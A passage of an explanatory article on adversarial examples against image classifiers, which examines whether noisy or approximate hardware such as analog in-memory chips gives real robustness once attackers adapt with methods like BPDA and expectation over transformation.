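# How hardware countermeasures affect adversarial robustness, and why it is rarely measured well

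## What are hardware countermeasures and adversarial robustness?

A hardware countermeasure is a property or mechanism of a chip that protects a machine-learning model from attack. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when an attacker has slightly altered its inputs. Some chips compute a little inaccurately, and researchers have asked whether this inaccuracy makes such attacks harder. Their results depend heavily on whether the attacker prepared the altered inputs for the chip being tested or for some other computer.

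### Adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration of an adversarial example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The altered picture is the adversarial example, and to a human it looks the same as the original.

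They explain this mostly with arithmetic. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the products. Suppose an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. The sum then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which can be large when $n$ is large. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify the altered panda image.

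The limit $\varepsilon$ is part of the definition, since an attacker with no limit could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state it formally. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $k$ for an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. An image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \varepsilon,$$

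and if $\hat{x}$ is still a valid image. The subscript $p$ says how to measure the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual choices: $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value, $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ. They add that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. A robustness figure means little until its author says which distance and which $\varepsilon$ it refers to.

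### Attackers and their attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. This is a strong assumption, which NIST makes mainly so that testers can see how a system performs in the worst case. NIST also counts adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

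In a transferred attack, someone with no access to the target builds adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the target, where they often work too. These attacks are especially important when the target runs on a chip that makes errors. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it and get practically the same outputs as a target on an ordinary digital processor, but a chip's errors make its outputs differ from the copy's. Even someone who knows every weight therefore does not know exactly what the chip computes.

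Tests of hardware use a fairly small stock of attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic white-box one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model with weights $\theta$ does worse on the correct label $y$. The attacker uses its gradient to choose which way to push each pixel. $\alpha$ is the size of the push, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside that set. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image is the fast gradient sign method, which caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that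 the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on networks whose gradients the attacker can compute properly, and unusual hardware may prevent that.

Carlini and Wagner do not fix $\varepsilon$ in advance. Their attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

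where $f$ (a different function from the class scores above) falls to zero or below exactly when the model outputs the class that the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attacker finds it by repeated trial. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of $f$, they ran 20 rounds of search for $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps in each, which makes 200,000 steps for one image. That is tolerable on a graphics card and a good deal less so on a laboratory chip.

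Square and OnePixel need only the scores or probabilities that the model gives each class, not gradients. In Square, the attacker overlays the image with thin vertical stripes, then recolours a square patch at a random position, changing the pixels as much as $\varepsilon$ permits. The attacker keeps the patch if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The patches get smaller over a run of up to 10,000 tries.

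OnePixel changes a single pixel by any amount, so its limit is on $L_0$. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, search for the pixel by differential evolution. They start with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and produce 400 more by combining existing ones. They then keep the better of each old and new pair, and repeat the process for up to 100 generations. They tested the attack on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. It succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original test images, depending on the network. A less restricted attack succeeded on 63.5% to 72.9% of another version of the test set, which included rotated, blurred and otherwise modified images.

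Gradient-free attacks can check for gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If PGD fails on a chip but Square succeeds within the same $\varepsilon$, adversarial examples exist within that bound and PGD missed them.

### Two purposes of hardware countermeasures

Some hardware countermeasures are meant to resist adversarial inputs. The attacker changes only the input, and the hope is that the chip's errors will disrupt a carefully tuned change. One candidate, analog in-memory computing, stores each weight as the conductance of a memory device, applies the inputs as voltages, and adds up the resulting currents inside the memory array. This gives a matrix product without moving the weights to a separate processor. The conductances are never exact and they fluctuate, so the product is noisy. Approximate arithmetic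 uses simplified digital circuits, such as multipliers with some of their logic left out, which save energy but return slightly wrong results. Undervolting runs a chip below its safe supply voltage, which also saves energy and causes occasional computing errors.

All of these are appealing partly because engineers already want them for efficiency. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) tested an IBM analog chip and stress that the robustness they observed came at no additional hardware cost.

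However, random noise in training images gave little protection against adversarial examples in an early experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ in every pixel. The networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Noise inside a chip during use may well behave differently, but the result makes it hard to assume that random errors will cancel errors chosen by an attacker.

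Other hardware countermeasures are meant to resist physical attacks, in which somebody eavesdrops on the machine or tampers with it. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) surveys these attacks. A chip's power consumption depends on the data it is processing, so anyone who can measure it may be able to infer a user's input or the model's weights. Power consumption is therefore a side channel, as are timing and electromagnetic emission. Memory keeps its contents for a short time after losing power, so a thief can move a memory module to another machine and read it. Fault injection causes errors deliberately. A glitch in the supply voltage can make a chip compute wrongly, and the Rowhammer attack flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, without physical contact.

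Designers counter these threats with several mechanisms. Side-channel protection makes power use or timing less informative. Fault detection catches wrong computations, for example by doing the work twice and comparing the results. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that it uses to repair a flipped one. Enclaves are isolated regions of a processor whose contents other software cannot read.

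An adversarial image, such as a panda altered so that a classifier labels it a gibbon, passes through all of these protections because the input is a valid image, the memory is intact and the arithmetic is correct. Physical protections can still help indirectly, because an attacker who cannot steal the weights knows less about the model. They can also interfere with other defences. For example, a fault detector that redoes every wrong multiplication would remove the errors that an undervolting defence depends on.

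### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both in their original form and under every attack tried within a stated limit. $R(h, A)$ is the robust accuracy of a model on hardware $h$ under a set of attacks $A$. Each input is tested against the strongest attack in $A$ for that input, which may differ from one image to the next.

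Many hardware papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correct outputs that an attack turns wrong. Lammie and colleagues chose it to compare platforms whose ordinary accuracy differs. If $C$ is the accuracy on unaltered inputs and $s$ is the success rate of the whole attack set, then robust accuracy is $R = C(1-s)$ on hardware that gives repeatable outputs. Noise usually lowers $C$, so a noisy chip can have a lower attack success rate without having higher robust accuracy. Lammie and colleagues' network classified 84.31% of unaltered test images correctly on the analog chip, 4.11 points fewer than in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If an attack succeeded half the time against the floating-point version, that version's robust accuracy would be 44.2%. The success rate on the chip would have to fall below about 47.6% for robust accuracy to improve.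 If it fell only to 49%, robust accuracy would drop slightly, to about 43.0%, even though the attack succeeded less often.

Both measures also depend on how good the attacks are. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so Carlini and Wagner point out that attacks can only establish an upper bound on robustness, and this bound can be loose. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it every time.

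### Transferred gain and effect under adaptation

Take one model, one set of test images and one $\varepsilon$. Let $h_0$ be the original hardware and $h_1$ the hardware with the countermeasure. Let $A_0$ be a set of attacks built for $h_0$, and $A_1$ a set built for $h_1$. The cheapest experiment reuses the old adversarial examples on the new hardware, and it measures the transferred gain:

$$T = R(h_1, A_0) - R(h_0, A_0).$$

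A more demanding experiment lets the attacker respond to the countermeasure, and it measures the effect under adaptation:

$$D = R(h_1, A_1) - R(h_0, A_0).$$

An invented example shows how much $T$ and $D$ can differ. A model has 30% robust accuracy without the countermeasure and 60% when the same adversarial examples are run on hardware with it, so $T$ is 30 points. The attacker then adapts, perhaps by averaging gradients over many noisy runs (expectation over transformation, EOT) or by using a smooth approximation of a computation that has no usable derivative (a surrogate gradient). Robust accuracy falls to 35%, so $D$ is 5 points. The other 25 points of $T$ came from using attacks designed for the hardware without the countermeasure.

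$D$ cannot exceed $T$ as long as $A_1$ includes everything in $A_0$. If the model classifies an input correctly under every attack in the larger set, it also does so under every attack in the smaller one. So $R(h_1, A_1) \leq R(h_1, A_0)$, and subtracting $R(h_0, A_0)$ from both sides gives $D \leq T$. (On noisy hardware, the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so the tester should score the old attacks on $h_1$ once and use those results in both $R(h_1, A_0)$ and $R(h_1, A_1)$.) A tester can easily meet the condition by keeping the old adversarial examples and counting an input as misclassified if either the old or the new attack succeeds. Otherwise, a poorly designed adaptive attack can succeed less often than the transferred one, which makes the countermeasure look better than it is. $D$ can also be negative if the new hardware makes the model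 easier to attack or less accurate.

Mismatch alone can produce a sizeable gap in accuracy, even without a countermeasure. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD when the attacker had full access to the network and 64% under transferred attacks, an 18-point difference due only to what the attacker could see.

A measured $D$ can also be unreliable, because each of its terms is an upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. If the testers have years of experience with $A_0$ but work on $A_1$ for only an afternoon, $D$ will be too high.

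$T$ is still the benefit that a device's owner gets if everyone who will ever attack the device has a digital copy of its model but cannot query the chip. Lammie and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial inputs made for one noisy chip are specific to that chip, and so are of little use against many devices at once. How much protection this gives depends on who the attackers are and what they can access.

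Simulation adds another gap, between the model of a chip and the chip itself. Lammie and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that nobody had verified the earlier studies they reviewed on real analog in-memory hardware. For their own main comparison, they built the attacks on a software model of their chip. They ran hardware-in-the-loop attacks, which use outputs or measurements from the hardware at every step, as a separate experiment because these attacks are hard to carry out on noisy devices. The question for this literature is therefore how often anyone has measured $D$ on real hardware against plausible attackers.

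## How can hardware weaken an attack, and how can an attacker adapt?

Hardware can make an attack fail in four ways. It can produce slightly different results from the attacker's copy of the model, behave randomly, hide information the attacker needs, or move the model's decision boundary (the inputs at which the output switches from one class to another) farther from the images the model has to classify. Only moving the boundary makes adversarial examples rarer. In the other cases they still exist, and the attacker needs a better way to find them. Most of the evidence about how well attackers adapt comes from software defences, which researchers have been proposing and breaking for over a decade.

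### The chip differs from the attacker's copy

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, but a chip built for running models computes only the forward pass, from the image to the class scores. The attacker usually gets the gradient from a backward pass through a digital copy of the model. If the chip rounds or distorts its results, the copy's gradient is for a slightly different function than the one the chip computes. PGD then changes some pixels in the wrong direction, and an image that fools the copy may not fool the chip.

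Rounding is the extreme case. A circuit that rounds 0.37 to 0.4 also rounds 0.38 to 0.4, so a tiny change to its input usually does nothing and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. PGD gets no direction at all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such gradients "shattered". Their remedy is the surrogate gradient, under the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence puts a processing step $q$ in front of a classifier $f$, and $q$ changes the image only a little, as JPEG compression does. The attacker computes $q$ exactly on the forward pass and pretends on the backward pass that it did nothing:

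$$\nabla_x f(q(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=q(\hat{x})}.$$

For the rounding circuit, this means assuming that the output rises in step with the input, which is true on average.

The method extends to a chip with $n$ layers. The attacker runs the image on the chip and records the output of each layer, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with $z_0 = x$. The digital copy supplies the derivatives. If $J_i(z_{i-1})$ is the matrix of derivatives of the copy's layer $i$, evaluated at the values that the chip actually produced, the surrogate gradient is

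$$\hat{g} = J_1(z_0)^\top J_2(z_1)^\top \cdots J_n(z_{n-1})^\top \, \nabla_{z_n} L(z_n, y).$$

PGD then uses $\hat{g}$ in place of the true gradient. This is a hardware-in-the-loop attack because every step accounts for the chip's errors. If the attacker can read only the final scores, $z_n$ comes from the chip and the other values come from the copy, which makes the gradient estimate rougher.

Running the real forward pass makes an attack much more effective. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth approximation for both the forward and backward passes, which is roughly equivalent to building an attack entirely on a digital copy. This failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) treat an image that fools the surrogate but not the target as a sign that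 the attack has failed. They recommend using a better surrogate, but admit that finding one is hard to automate.

Designers need a chip to classify ordinary images about as well as the original model does, so they keep its computations close to the original. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly wrong gradients are still good enough if the attacker takes more steps, so this similarity makes the attacker's job easier. It doesn't prove that the original model's gradients will work against the chip, because two functions can agree on ordinary images and still have different slopes.

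EMPIR is a software defence that resembles a hardware one because it uses low-precision arithmetic. It takes a majority vote among three networks, one at full precision and two whose weights and intermediate values have two to four bits. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy under PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% with a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.031$, less than a third of the original limit. The low-precision layers did little to hinder the attack, and the defence's code already included a surrogate gradient for them.

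A function is harder to approximate when its output jumps in response to small changes in the input. In the defence called k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), each layer keeps its $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so changing the input by less than 0.1% can change which outputs are kept. The gradient is therefore correct only within a tiny region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack succeeded more or less by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. This reduced the accuracy of the strongest version of the defence from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. On a chip, the same attack would need two million physical runs per image.

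### The hardware is random

A fixed error, such as a weight that is always 2% too high, makes the chip differ from the copy in the same way on every run, while noise changes from run to run. The gradient an attacker computes from one noisy run is therefore for a version of the model that later runs won't exactly repeat.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the noise out. Let $f_r$ be the model under a particular draw $r$ of the noise. The attacker tries to raise the average loss, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

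$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

How large $n$ must be depends on how strong the noise is compared with the gradient. Take one pixel whose true gradient component is $g = 0.1$, and suppose that noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$ affects every reading. PGD uses only the sign of the component. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the runs are independent, the average of $n$ readings has the right sign with probability

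$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{|g|\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One run gives the right sign 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Averaging 100 runs raises this to 84%, and 400 runs to 98%. The number of runs grows with the square of the noise, so a component of 0.01 would need 40,000 runs for the same 98%.

PGD averages out some of the noise even without EOT. Suppose the attacker takes 100 steps, with one noisy gradient reading per step, and the true gradient hardly changes. The pixel moves in the right direction on about 54 of those steps. Ignoring the limit $\varepsilon$, its net movement is in the right direction about three times in four. Ordinary PGD can therefore do quite well against moderate noise, and adding EOT may help little.

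Attackers have often needed few runs. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some of a network's outputs during use. Its designers tested it with a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged ten gradients at each, and reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled from that range with EOT, and accuracy on images the network originally classified correctly fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

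An attack on a randomised defence can also fail because it averages the wrong quantity or pursues the wrong goal. Mixup Inference blends each input with other randomly chosen images. Its original evaluation ran PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial examples, but each run had failed, and so did the average. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over several blends at every step of the attack. Another defence, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to an input and rejects it if the scores shift suspiciously. Its original evaluation reported detecting 71.4% of attacks even when PGD was combined with EOT. PGD had been producing images with abnormally high confidence, which made them detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead used EOT to aim for the scores of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

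An attacker may not need EOT for some kinds of noise. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked SAP, random dropout and added Gaussian noise in three ways: with plain PGD, with EOT, and with the randomness switched off while they built the adversarial examples. Switching it off worked about as well as EOT and took much less computation. They attribute this to the defences all varying around a single ordinary network, which an attacker can target instead. Noise in an analog chip also varies around a single set of stored weights, so the same method may work there, as long as the chip's fixed errors are small or the attacker's copy includes them.

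Randomness can even help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues examined a randomised classifier that got unaltered test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, purely because of its randomness. An attacker could get an error by submitting the same unaltered image repeatedly. With a 5% error rate, 14 tries are enough for a better than even chance of at least one mistake.

### The hardware hides information

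Some hardware keeps an attacker from reading the weights, intermediate values or scores, so the attacker cannot directly compute the surrogate gradient above.

If the scores are visible, the attacker can estimate a gradient by raising and lowering one pixel value at a time and comparing the results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a complete estimate takes 6,144 queries. Square and similar attacks avoid making this estimate by trying larger changes and keeping those that help. If only the final label is visible, decision-based attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues write that even these attacks can match gradient attacks when run to convergence.

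Noise makes queries much less reliable. In Square, a random fluctuation in the score can make a useless patch seem effective. Tramèr and colleagues note that both score-based and decision-based attacks do poorly against randomised defences. Square's failure on a noisy chip is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, because the noise may have disrupted Square as well as PGD. The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, as in EOT, with a similar increase in computation.

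Transferred attacks need no queries, but they are often weak. Their success depends on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target, and a second network trained with the same design is usually not close enough. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. They are much stronger when the attacker has a nearly identical model, as someone with the chip's original weights does.

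The attacker may also recover what the hardware hides. They can query the model to get labels for training a substitute, or use side channels to extract the weights. Encryption or an enclave may make recovery considerably harder, but the protection ends once the attacker learns the hidden information.

How much secrecy a tester should assume is partly a matter of judgement. Athalye and colleagues think a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't prevent it. That seems right for a chip that is merely slow or awkward to use, but not for a device that locks itself after 1,000 queries, if the lock really works. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that have failed against attackers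 with full access might still hold against weaker ones, comparing nine defences under black-box attackers who adapt to them with varying strength. A defence can have some value against such attackers, as long as its designers claim no more than that.

### Software defences under adapted attacks

Designers of software defences have relied on mismatch and randomness many times, often without realising it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full access. Seven of the defences depended on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of these completely and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly under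 their attack.

Hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then selected thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences and, using only existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one below what its designers had claimed. Most fell to the level of an undefended model. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

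| Defence | Limit ($L_\infty$) | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under adapted attack | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros) | 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a second network) | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
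| k-WTA with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes (combines many yes-or-no classifiers) | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity (trains several networks to disagree) | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

All of these results are on CIFAR-10. Mixup Inference had a relatively high robust accuracy of 43.9%, but the underlying network had 42.5% without the defence, so nearly all of the claimed gain disappeared.

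Some of the original mistakes were simple. The original evaluation of the ensemble-diversity defence ran PGD for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, a different kind of attack to 5%, and repeats of that attack to zero. No single change reduced accuracy to zero, which may be why it is so easy to stop testing too early.

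Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate distinct ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They also stress that some of those ideas may still have merit in another form. Even so, the record gives good reason to doubt a hardware defence that has been tested only against attacks built for ordinary processors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them, but it relies mainly on these older studies and adds no new tests of the defences.

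### The hardware moves the decision boundary

The two defences from ICLR 2018 that did not depend on gradient masking were both forms of adversarial training. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the designer looks for weights $\theta$ that do well on the worst allowed change to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

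This changes which images the model gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues had full access and knew exactly how the defence worked, but they measured 47% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and could not disprove the designers' claims. An attacker cannot remove this kind of gain by adapting, because many of the adversarial examples they are looking for no longer exist.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and gives little protection against kinds of change that the training did not include. It is still the natural standard of comparison for a hardware countermeasure.

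Hardware could move the boundary too. Hardware-aware training exposes a network to simulated noise, and the network may learn a boundary that lies farther from typical images. Noise during use can also blur the boundary, because the chip's average output is an average over many slightly different networks. If this average is harder to fool, EOT will not undo the benefit, because EOT attacks that average, and $D$ from the previous section would stay positive.

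Adding a masking defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness. Adversarial training reached 47% accuracy alone, but only 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. The designers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so the model never learned to resist stronger attacks. Adversarial training on a simulated noisy chip carries the same risk if the simulation's gradients are poor.

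A few randomised defences have held up when their designers tested them with EOT. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) combined adversarial training with Gaussian noise in one of a network's later layers, and took a majority vote over 100 noisy runs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.00% under plain PGD and 54.60% under EOT with 100 samples per step, so averaging over the noise did not help the attacker. However, nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training. Under a stronger set of six attacks, the network scored 51.00% with noise and 50.64% with the noise switched off. Voting also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 80.51% to 77.68%.

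Wang and colleagues' own defence uses no adversarial training. They split a network into two blocks and trained up to 30 versions of each. A random switch picks one version of each block on every run, giving up to 900 possible networks. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, two forms of PGD succeeded on 51.1% and 54.5% of images, compared with 100% against SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise. EOT helped the attacker only marginally, and averaging more than ten gradients brought no significant gain.

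These results need some caution because the designers ran the tests themselves and used targeted attacks, which succeed less often than untargeted ones because they must produce one particular wrong class. Wang and colleagues also warn, in an appendix, that a defence's insensitivity to EOT does not show that it is resistant, since the ordinary gradients might already have been good, as in Addepalli and colleagues' network, or EOT might have been failing too. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that noise-injecting defences often owe their apparent robustness to gradient masking, and that the usual five warning signs are not enough to tell whether a given defence does. Ordinary chip noise is also a poor imitation of random switching, because a chip would have to store many separately trained blocks to get the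 same effect.

### Noise with a provable guarantee

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, gives noise a firmer role. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and outputs the most common class. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel and that the model picks the top class with probability $p_A$, which is more than one half. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap heavily, provided that $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. Whatever the network does, the probability of the top class cannot fall below

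$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, so the top class keeps its majority, as long as the shift is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The guarantee covers every possible attack within that radius, including attacks adapted to the defense.

The radius is usually small. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, then $R$ is about 0.32. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit in the tests above, gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, more than five times $R$. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. Addepalli and colleagues attacked a smoothed network within the 8/255 limit and let it reject images it was unsure about. Its robust accuracy on the images it accepted was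 only 16.17%.

The defender also needs many samples, because it can only estimate $p_A$. Suppose every noisy copy gets the same label, which is the best possible outcome, and the defender wants 99.9% confidence. With ten copies, the defender can conclude only that $p_A$ is above 0.501, which gives a radius of about 0.0007. A hundred copies raise the radius to 0.38, and 100,000 copies raise it to 0.95.

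An analog chip's noise does not meet these requirements, because the theorem assumes Gaussian noise of fixed size on the input, while the chip's noise arises in its stored weights and summed currents. The theorem would apply to the first layer's outputs, $z = Wx$, if the chip added independent Gaussian noise of known size to them. A change $\delta$ in the image moves $z$ by at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|_2$, where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any input, so the guaranteed radius for the image would be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)/\|W\|$. But noise in the weights is multiplied by the input, so its size changes when the attacker changes the image, and the formula no longer holds.

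The defender must also know the size and distribution of the noise. A guarantee based on $\sigma = 0.25$ is wrong if the real value falls to 0.15 on a cold day or as the chip ages. Fixed errors in the weights do not count towards $\sigma$, because they are the same on every run. The occasional errors in an undervolted processor are not Gaussian, and they may depend on the data.

The other obstacle is the need for repeated runs. A majority vote over 100 runs uses about 100 times the energy of one run, and saving energy was much of the reason for using such a chip. A device that runs each image only once has no guarantee for its answer. To get a guarantee, a designer could generate Gaussian noise digitally and add it to the image before it reaches the chip. This would satisfy the theorem if the chip's own noise were independent of the added noise, but the protection would then come from the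 added noise, and an ordinary processor could provide the same protection.

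## What have tests on analog hardware shown?

In simulations of analog chips, most of the robustness seen under transferred attacks disappears once the attacker has a good model of the hardware. On a physical IBM chip, some robustness remained under an attack that used the chip itself, although that attack could have been stronger. To compare these results, it helps to know where an analog chip's errors come from and which of them repeat.

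### How a crossbar multiplies

The part of an analog chip that multiplies is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. The chip converts each input number to a voltage $V_i$ and applies it to row $i$. The device joining row $i$ to column $j$ has a conductance $G_{ij}$, a measure of how easily current flows through it, so by Ohm's law it passes a current of $V_i G_{ij}$. The currents from all the devices in a column flow into one wire and add up:

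$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}.$$

This is one entry of a matrix product. A converter at the end of the column turns the current back into a digital number. All the columns work at once, so the crossbar computes the whole product in one step.

Conductances cannot be negative but weights can, so designers store each weight as the difference between two conductances. The IBM chip that Lammie and colleagues tested has 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 cells, enough for about 4.2 million weights. Each cell contains four phase-change devices, two for the positive part of the weight and two for the negative part. A phase-change device stores a value by setting how much of a tiny piece of material is crystalline rather than glassy.

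Random errors enter the sum in three places:

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\left(G_{ij} + p_{ij} + r_{ij}(t)\right) + o_j(t).$$

The programming noise $p_{ij}$ arises because the chip cannot set a conductance exactly, and it stays the same until someone rewrites the weight. The read noise $r_{ij}(t)$ is a flicker in the conductance that changes from one use to the next. The output noise $o_j(t)$ comes mainly from the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of the column.

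If each weight in a column has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the error in the current has standard deviation $\sigma_w \|V\|_2$. Larger inputs therefore produce larger errors, whereas the size of output noise does not depend on the input.

The conductances also drift over time. When Lammie and colleagues simulated drift in a network that classified CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week.

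Other errors are deterministic, so they repeat exactly when the input and weights are the same. One such error comes from the resistance of the wires, which causes a device far along a row to receive less than the full voltage. The size of the drop depends on the other voltages and conductances in the crossbar. The error is worse in large crossbars and in those whose devices conduct well.

Engineers generally try to remove or compensate for all of these errors. Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, looked for programming pulses that reduce noise, drift and differences between cells. Weights trained in the ordinary way can lose a lot of accuracy when moved to analog devices, so Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*,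 trained networks to tolerate the errors. Nearly every network in the IBM tests below had this kind of hardware-aware training.

### Attacks built for the wrong hardware

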